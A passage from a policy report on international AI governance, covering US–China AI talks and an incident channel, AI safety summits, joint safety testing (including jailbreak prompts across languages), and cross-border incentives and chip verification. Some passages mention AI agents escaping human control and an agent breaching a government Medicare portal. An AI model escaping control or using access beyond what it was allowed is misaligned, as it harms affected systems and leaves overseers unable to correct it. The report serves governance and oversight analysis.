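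Neither country can check whether the other keeps to the agreement. The agreement also covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still give false warnings to the person who makes it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views the newsletter summarises, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Sun wants the two countries to agree on red lines, work out more detailed controls, and bring in other nuclear powers.

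The two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue, which Xiao (2026) finds remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI. China's announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, and could begin within four to eight weeks. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure whether the new channels would prove useful.

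The talks took about four months to begin. Officials held the first session in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent was due to lead the American side.

Trade talks are an unusual setting for discussing escaped AI agents, and they make it easier for either side to exchange safety work for concessions on chips or tariffs, which Sheehan wanted to avoid. But the two governments already hold trade talks regularly, so AI officials did not have to wait for a new forum. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary from the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, a person involved on the Chinese side said the two countries planned to take up specific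 issues in November because time was so short.

### Two descriptions of one agreement

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's version, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

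| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese text never uses the term. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the two versions probably cover the same systems. The difference would matter if an official later argued that a fairly simple hacking agent was not "super intelligence" and so required no warning.

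The two governments also stressed different aims. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's list of outcomes mentions neither subject. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

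The U.S. and Chinese militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it could help if a military AI system caused a crisis. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as producing small steps but no major breakthrough. That seems right, since the two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other but did not accept any limit on what they build.

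### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Bessent gave two descriptions of the agreement that differ in meaning. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Under the first description, a person would have to take part each time a drone chose a target. Under the second, a general could approve an operation and leave AI to choose thousands of targets.

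The Chinese account doesn't make clear which one Xi accepted, if either. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

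It is also unclear whether the promised dialogue took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape human control (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)). The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting mentions neither a session nor the incident channel. As late as 24 November, Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next session was set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced one since.

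Officials may have met privately, or discussed AI in Shenzhen without calling it a session of the dialogue. But outsiders can't tell whether the two sides settled any of the issues they had postponed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The talks have not eased the competition. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again three days before the leaders met. Ng (2026) found in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls was unresolved despite the leaders' warmth.

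### How would a warning reach the other government?

Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. The developer has to notice the break-in and tell the US government. An American official has to decide it is serious enough to report, and then contact an office in Beijing that can reach the power company and understands the problem.

The September agreement covers only contact between the two governments, and leaves most details of that contact open. Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger an alert or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz also found it unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give.

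The first step, from the developer to its own government, may cause the longest delay. The Australian government did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. With a similar delay in the power company example, no warning would go through the channel for three months, even if both governments wanted to use it. The channel therefore needs domestic laws that require developers to report break-ins quickly, which California's SB 53 usually does not do. The Australian case also shows the limits of an arrangement between two countries, since Australia would not have been part of it.

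Proposals for the channel disagree about how strict it should be. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to define serious risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by criminals, but leave clear attacks by one state on the other to other channels.

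A voluntary channel is easier to start, and the threat of a penalty could make a government less willing to admit an incident. But a voluntary channel could let a government stay silent about the incidents it found most embarrassing, such as the escape of a hacking agent built by its own intelligence service. Excluding deliberate attacks from the channel is also hard, because in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident is an attack.

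Those hours can matter. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A channel for such cases needs people on duty day and night who can say at once, "This was our system, and we did not order it." A full technical report can follow.

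*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a Cold War model for this, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. The centers operate around the clock. Arms control agreements specify many of the messages they send, such as notices of missile launches, so the staff use the connection routinely and know that it works.

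The centres also depend on other agreements to set which messages each side must send. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped sending most of the notices that treaty required, but it continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The AI channel has no such list of required messages yet. The two governments could start with regular test messages and notices of incidents that are already public, which would give their staff practice without revealing secrets.

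They would also have to write the definitions together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also quoted in the newsletter, supports sharing incident reports and test methods but says China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone.

### Four summits

The wider diplomatic record began at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government held the first AI Safety Summit.

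| Summit | Who backed the main statement | What else came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | A shared scientific report, and plans for government testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Safety commitments from 16 companies, and plans for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Money for public-interest AI projects |
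| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Company commitments on usage data and tests in more languages |

The Bletchley declaration, which was not binding, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The UK and the US announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, and Japan, Singapore and others followed. Some of these governments might have founded an institute anyway, but the summit gave them a deadline and a public occasion to announce it.

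More countries attended the later summits, which focused less on severe risks. The first was called the "AI Safety Summit". Paris then hosted an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit", with more discussion of jobs, development and access to AI. These are reasonable subjects for countries that don't build frontier models. But a statement that over 80 governments can sign is unlikely to require much of the few that have frontier developers.

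### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company had to explain when it would consider a risk intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If it could not do so, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20.

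By the end of 2025, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. All 12 had signed the commitments in Seoul, so by this count 60 percent of the signatories had kept their promise to publish a policy, which was the easiest one to check, though some published theirs late. None of the Chinese signatories was among the 12, although 17 Chinese companies made separate safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024.

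The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to judge, because each company sets its own threshold. A company can also change its policy. Anthropic had signed in Seoul, but no government or other body had the power to object when it dropped its promise to pause.

Several companies that had no safety framework in May 2024 published one around the time of the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline in the Seoul commitments influenced them. California then legally required large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice also calls for one from signatories. Lawmakers could use companies' existing frameworks as examples instead of inventing a new requirement.

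### What have the safety institutes done together?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The network can't order a developer to provide a model, delay a release or fix a fault.

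Its main technical work has been a series of joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model to compare their methods. The second, larger test examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages.

Singapore led the second exercise, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They ran the tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

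The testers gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also reviewed answers.

The safeguards varied by language and kind of harm, so a model that refused a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. The automatic judge disagreed with the human reviewers and was more reliable in some cases than in others. The reviewers needed clearer instructions about what counted as acceptable. Literal translation also caused problems, because a prompt about a scam common in one country may make little sense in another.

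Disagreements between judges can change which model or language looks safe. Suppose a model gives 50 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts in English and 50 to the same prompts in Telugu. Accurate human reviewers would find 50 failures in each language. An automatic judge that catches 90 percent of the unsafe English answers but only 60 percent of the Telugu ones would report 45 in English and 30 in Telugu, so the model would look a third safer in Telugu. A laboratory that relied on the automatic judge would work on the English safeguards first, even though both languages need equal attention.

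A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores, because methods for testing agents were still immature.

These exercises improved the tests, but there is little evidence that they made any model safer. The models in the language exercise were already public, so a bad result could not have stopped their release. The US is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although most leading developers are American.

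Government institutes have had clearer results from working directly with developers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US institute, CAISI, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse after tests by the British institute. In both cases OpenAI gave the testers access and had a commercial reason to fix the problems they found.

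### Bodies that collect evidence, and one treaty

| Body | Who belongs | What it can do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, advised by nominees of about 30 countries, the EU, OECD and UN | Review evidence without recommending policy | Second edition in February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Publish yearly assessments | Appointed in February 2026 |
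| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies and other groups taking part | Discuss cooperation and share practices | First met in July 2026, with New York to host in 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, UK, US, Canada and Japan | Bind the states that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to interested countries, under China's plan | Coordinate rules and help countries gain access to AI | Proposed by China in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai |

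The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a discussion in which one speaker said the report's purpose was to give governments "ground truth" while deliberately leaving policy to them.

Leaving out policy recommendations has probably helped the report reach people who disagree about what to do. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited it to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue. If US and Chinese officials accept the same evidence, they can spend their time discussing how to respond. But governments can still ignore the report, and the US, which supported the first edition,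 declined to back the second.

Scientists have also tried to agree on what research is needed. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of an international meeting in May. Its contributors include researchers from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI safety institute. One aim was to encourage governments and companies to invest in safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities. The document is useful guidance for funders, but it does not commit anyone to fund research.

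General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, created the two UN bodies. The scientific panel resembles the *International AI Safety Report* but covers a broader subject and answers to nearly every government. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can therefore speak to most of the world, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, has rejected it from the start.

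The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, with thousands of participants, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists its four themes as safe and trustworthy AI, AI's opportunities and implications, gaps between countries, and human rights. The safety session lasted nearly three hours (United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*).

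The Dialogue's mandate, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, is to discuss cooperation and share lessons, so the Dialogue cannot impose duties. Before it met, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommended giving it a roadmap for turning priorities into practical steps. Without one, each yearly meeting could start the discussion over. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) consider the UN forum to be advancing, though the main obstacle is the one named in their title, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

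The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify the treaty, rather than only sign it, must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. It takes effect once five states, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, which had not happened by early 2026.

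The treaty would do little about the risks that worry the United States and China most. It does not cover national defence, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also largely leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use, so an AI agent that escaped during a developer's internal test could easily fall outside it. States can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The treaty provides for reports and meetings between members but no fines.

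China's proposed organisation differs in that it would also offer help with technology, not only talk about rules, which gives poorer countries a reason to join. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal did not include inspections of frontier models, and the US is unlikely to accept a Chinese-led body as a judge of American developers.

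### Useful habits or a substitute for commitments?

Supporters of these efforts argue that governments must get into the habit of talking before they can agree on anything harder. In a September article, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that if an official's first call to Beijing comes during a crisis, neither side will know whom to trust or what the other means by "loss of control". Former US officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, also expect talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

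Sceptics reply that talks can let leaders appear to act while developers carry on as before. Writing in Caixin, Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think the US gained little from its three summits with China in 2026, though they were judging the whole relationship, not just AI.

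Talks can replace commitments only if governments would otherwise have made some. That seems unlikely for the United States, which refused to sign even a non-binding statement in Paris. It is more reasonable to worry about companies, because lawmakers may decide that a voluntary promise makes a law unnecessary. But after companies made voluntary promises in Seoul, their frameworks helped lead to legal duties, at least in California and the EU.

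A stronger criticism of the US–China talks is that they are not yet regular. The two governments held one official session in May 2024 and another in September 2026, 28 months later, and a change of American president was enough to interrupt them. American and Soviet naval officers met every year under their 1972 agreement, even when relations were bad. The United States and China could fix a date for each session and name the offices that will answer the incident channel without revealing secrets or slowing any developer. If they don't do even that after the Miami summit, the sceptics will have by far the better case.

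## Can safety incentives work across borders?

A government's rewards and penalties mostly affect companies in its own territory. To influence developers elsewhere, it can set conditions for selling in its market, accept another country's safety tests so that developers only have to pass once, or join an agreement whose members deny some benefits to outsiders.

### Selling into a large market

Suppose a South Korean developer sells a model in the United States, and the US government starts to reward certified models. The developer could certify the version it sells everywhere, make a separate certified version for the American market, or stay uncertified and lose some customers. People outside the United States benefit only if the developer certifies the version it sells everywhere.

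Arbel expects tax credits for buyers of certified AI to have this effect, because American credits for energy-efficient products supposedly did. In Arbel's account, Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned their products to qualify.

Arbel gives no data for this, and there are other explanations. The United States has had compulsory efficiency standards for cars since the 1970s and for many appliances since the 1980s, so foreign manufacturers had to meet them whether or not buyers got a credit. The federal credit for home solar panels set no minimum efficiency, so it gave panel makers no reason to redesign their products. Testing the claim would mean checking whether foreign products clustered just above the threshold for a credit, and whether manufacturers then sold the same designs in other countries. Without such a test, the example shows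 only that exporters probably adapt to the rules of a large market.

Better-documented cases come from the European Union. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide. In 2023, for example, Apple gave its new iPhones everywhere the charging port that EU law was about to require. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's privacy law to its customers around the world in 2018.

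Other companies have limited the effect of EU law to Europe. In 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which meant the EU's privacy law no longer covered them. Apple opened iPhones to rival app stores in the EU but not in most other countries. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its AI models from the EU.

Whether a developer applies a local safety rule worldwide depends largely on the cost of making two versions of its product. Suppose EU law requires safety training that costs $10 million, and training a second model without it would cost $200 million. The developer will sell the safer model everywhere. If the law instead requires a filter that costs one cent per conversation, and a tenth of the developer's five billion yearly conversations take place in the EU, the filter costs $5 million a year there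 and $50 million worldwide. The developer may well use it only in the EU. Rules about how companies train and test a model should therefore be applied worldwide more often than rules about filters or users' rights.

A country can't use market access to influence a developer that doesn't need its market. Many Chinese models, for example, are free to download, so an American business that uses one may pay only the cloud company that hosts it. A credit on that payment would give the Chinese developer little reason to change the model. Conditions on market access also do little about a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own use.

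### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition is an agreement between states to accept each other's tests or certificates. If a safety evaluation cost $2 million and ten countries each required one, a developer would save $18 million by passing only once. This saving would reward developers for meeting the common standard without using public money.

Regulators in two countries can easily mean different things by a pass. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a dangerous hacking task on each attempt. A regulator that allows one attempt per test will see it succeed in 5 percent of tests, while one that allows ten will see at least one success in about 40 percent. If both regulators fail models that succeed in more than 20 percent of tests, the model will pass in one country and fail in the other.

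The regulators would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools the model can use, whether its safeguards are on, and what counts as failure. The first regulator would also have to share enough of the model's answers for the second to grade a sample itself. A certificate would also need an expiry date. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points out that models change after release because developers update them and users discover new abilities.

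The second regulator must also know that the tested model is the one on sale. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI, an American research institute that studies AI risk, discusses techniques that could catch a developer trying to substitute a weaker model during a test. MIRI expects minimal versions of these techniques soon, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. It also considers the science of evaluation too immature to keep up with the models.

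Secrecy limits how far rival countries can cooperate on safety testing. Singer wants American and Chinese experts to discuss how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But Singer would not let them share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology, or reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data. Those restrictions are sensible, but a regulator that can't see a test's questions can't judge how meaningful a pass is. Full recognition of test results therefore seems realistic between allies, and between rivals only on less sensitive matters such as reliability.

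Drug regulation suggests a more modest form of cooperation. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed in principle to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. They did not fully do so for human medicines until 2019, after each side had assessed the other's inspectors. Each still decides for itself which drugs to approve. AI regulators could similarly accept each other's test results and make their own decisions about release. This would save developers less than if regulators also accepted each other's release decisions, but stricter regulators could keep their own standards.

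### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger system, in which an International AI Organization would certify that a state's laws and regulators meet a minimum standard. The state would license its own companies. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

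The proposal resembles existing arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Because national regulators would do the inspections, a state with frontier developers would not have to show the developers' secrets to foreign officials.

Under one version of the standard, states would license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would also license the companies that train such models, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

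Trade penalties often fail because each government hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues propose requiring states to write the penalties into their own laws before they can be certified. The penalties would then apply unless a government acted to stop them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one large market left, others could follow, which would weaken or end the agreement.

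The import rule would be hard to apply to ordinary goods, because a customs officer couldn't tell whether a shirt factory had used an uncertified chatbot to write its emails. The rule is more practical for AI services and for products that contain a model, such as robots. It covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the projects that worry rival governments most.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

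*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) studies a similar problem, in which each country pays for its own cuts in carbon emissions but most of the benefit goes to others. In the simplest version of the model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price of *θγ*, where *γ* is the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide and *θ* is the country's share of the world economy. With ten equal countries, each would choose a tenth of the ideal price. Groups formed without penalties would have only two or three members and, in the ten-country example, would raise the price to a fifth of the ideal.

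A climate club would require members to have a minimum carbon price and let them put a tariff on all imports from non-members. The table shows the yearly effect on the United States in 2011 dollars, assuming the carbon price is $25 a ton and all other rich countries have joined.

| Tariff on non-members | US stays out | US joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.0 billion | −$1.2 billion | −$8.2 billion |
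| 4 percent | −$8.6 billion | $35.5 billion | $44.1 billion |

Most of the $44.1 billion comes from the tariffs that the United States would impose on countries that haven't joined. Even without that income, the United States would be $7.4 billion better off joining than staying out, because its own exports would avoid tariffs.

In every version Nordhaus tested, no country joined without a penalty. A 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains at a carbon price of $25 a ton, and a 5 percent tariff achieved nearly all of them at $50. At $100 a ton, most countries preferred to pay the tariff unless it was close to 10 percent. Using a later model, Bourany (2024) also finds that a club can attract more members only by lowering its carbon tax. An AI club would probably face the same choice between a strict standard and a wide membership.

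The penalty can be small if joining is already almost worthwhile for a country. In the first section's example, a government that counted only benefits to its own residents saw $9 million of benefits from a measure that cost $10 million, so any penalty above $1 million for not adopting the measure would make adopting it worthwhile. Racing for superintelligence is more tempting. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of about 7 points would stop a state from racing if it expected its rival to pause, but the penalty would have to be about 22 points if the state expected its rival to race.

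Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which is doubtful for China or the United States. A club of smaller countries could not easily punish either one, so the two would probably have to join it together. Carbon prices are much easier to compare than safety standards, since a government could pass a strict AI law and hardly enforce it.

### What made the ozone treaty work?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a working club. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Every UN member state eventually joined the protocol.

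The Montreal Protocol's trade rules, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, banned members from importing the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them from 1993. Members later had to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans by proving that it followed the same limits. Members also had to discourage exports to non-members of technology for making CFCs, but could still export equipment for recycling or destroying them. An AI club should similarly let its members export safety technology, because everyone gains when outsiders get better safeguards.

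According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the trade rules. Some wanted to attract members, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries without limits. An AI club would have both reasons to adopt such rules.

Poorer members got extra time to comply, and a fund paid for their switch to other chemicals. When members miss their targets, the treaty mainly helps them and reserves punishment for extreme cases, according to the World Bank. The promised money was not entirely secure. Duval asks whether a rich country breaks the treaty if it fails to pay its share.

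Industry's support mattered too. The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for years. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why it changed its mind in 1986. CFCs earned little profit, and DuPont had already identified substitutes that it expected to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes by limiting CFCs. It also wanted the limits to cover its competitors, because US producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market when the United States banned CFCs in spray cans. European producers accepted limits reluctantly.

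| Condition | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | A small number of chemical companies | Very few companies make the most advanced chips |
| Something officials can count | Tonnes of CFCs | Chips, but not dangerous abilities |
| A profitable substitute | Yes, at a higher price | Mostly missing |
| A widely accepted warning | The ozone hole, discovered in 1985 | Hacking incidents, whose importance people dispute |
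| Little military value | Yes | No |

AI clearly meets only the first condition. A developer that already tests its models carefully might support a treaty that made its rivals do the same, just as DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs. But DuPont could replace CFCs with a different product. The safer alternative to a dangerous model is usually the same model after more safety work, and customers won't pay five times as much for that. AI's military value is an even greater difficulty, because a state that limits its AI could fall behind its enemies, which was not a risk with CFCs.

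### What can inspectors check?

An agreement also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it. Chips are the easiest place to start because companies can count them and few factories can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things inspectors could check now or soon.

| Question | Way to check | Main weakness |
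|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Satellite images and power records | Small or hidden sites |
| Who is using cloud computing? | Billing and allocation records | Privately owned chips |
| Where is a particular chip? | The time it takes to answer a signal | Needs suitable software on the chip |
| What are known chips doing? | Chip security features, network taps and power sensors | Hardware that nobody has built or fully tested |
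| Is anyone hiding a project? | Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Loyal staff who keep quiet |

A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network for checking chips' locations this way would cost under $1 million over several years.

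*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud providers report twice a year how much computing power each customer used. They would calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed used, and the time in seconds. For example, a customer who rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40 percent of that speed would reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in 29 days.

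That is also about the smallest data centre that a satellite can reliably find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like a supermarket or hotel from above. Such a site would take about 290 days to reach the EU threshold, but only 29 to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence.

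Koopmanschap and Barten also report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Other sources could probably account for many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. A state that concealed a site might, with difficulty, hide 100,000 chips. A treaty could require new chips to be tracked from the factory, but it could never guarantee that all the existing ones had been found.

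Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to find out, and think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence rely on people and could start fairly soon. The other three use security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these technical checks until research advances substantially.

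Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If an inspector asked, the owner would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. The design is still only an outline. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into a chip to check the owner's account of what the chip is doing. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200, and a treaty would need the method to work across thousands of chips whose owner was trying to evade detection.

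Estimates of how long this will take depend on the method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, estimates that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would involve adding special devices to existing data centres and building a separate one, trusted by both sides, to analyse the results in private. Ansari found that the tools treaties most need, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. According to one estimate Ansari cites, such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

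Even perfect monitoring of chips would not show whether a model is safe. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might confirm that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain level on a test, without knowing whether meeting that limit made it safe.

### Should chips be part of the bargain?

China wants advanced chips and the United States wants assurance about Chinese AI, but two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, oppose trading one for the other. Singer recalls that the 2024 Geneva talks went badly partly because the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. Singer thinks the United States should refuse "chips for safety" now, as it did then.

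Sheehan objects that a government will do safety work badly if it sees the work only as a concession. This objection is strongest for research, because nobody can order a scientist to have a good idea, and weaker for simple duties that inspectors can check. If a Chinese company let inspectors count its chips only because it wanted more chips, the count would be just as useful.

A better reason for caution is that a government can break its promise after receiving the chips, which last for years. If the United States delivered 100,000 chips in return for a promise to test models, China could stop testing and keep the chips. At the speed in the earlier example, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, every 29 days. The chips would also increase the danger that the promise was meant to reduce. And China might delay safety measures it already wanted, in the hope of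 getting chips in return.

Delivering a small batch of chips after each inspection would limit the loss. Ansari describes another option, in which a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal performance if its licence expires. The seller could then withdraw the reward, but few governments would want a rival to be able to switch off their data centres.

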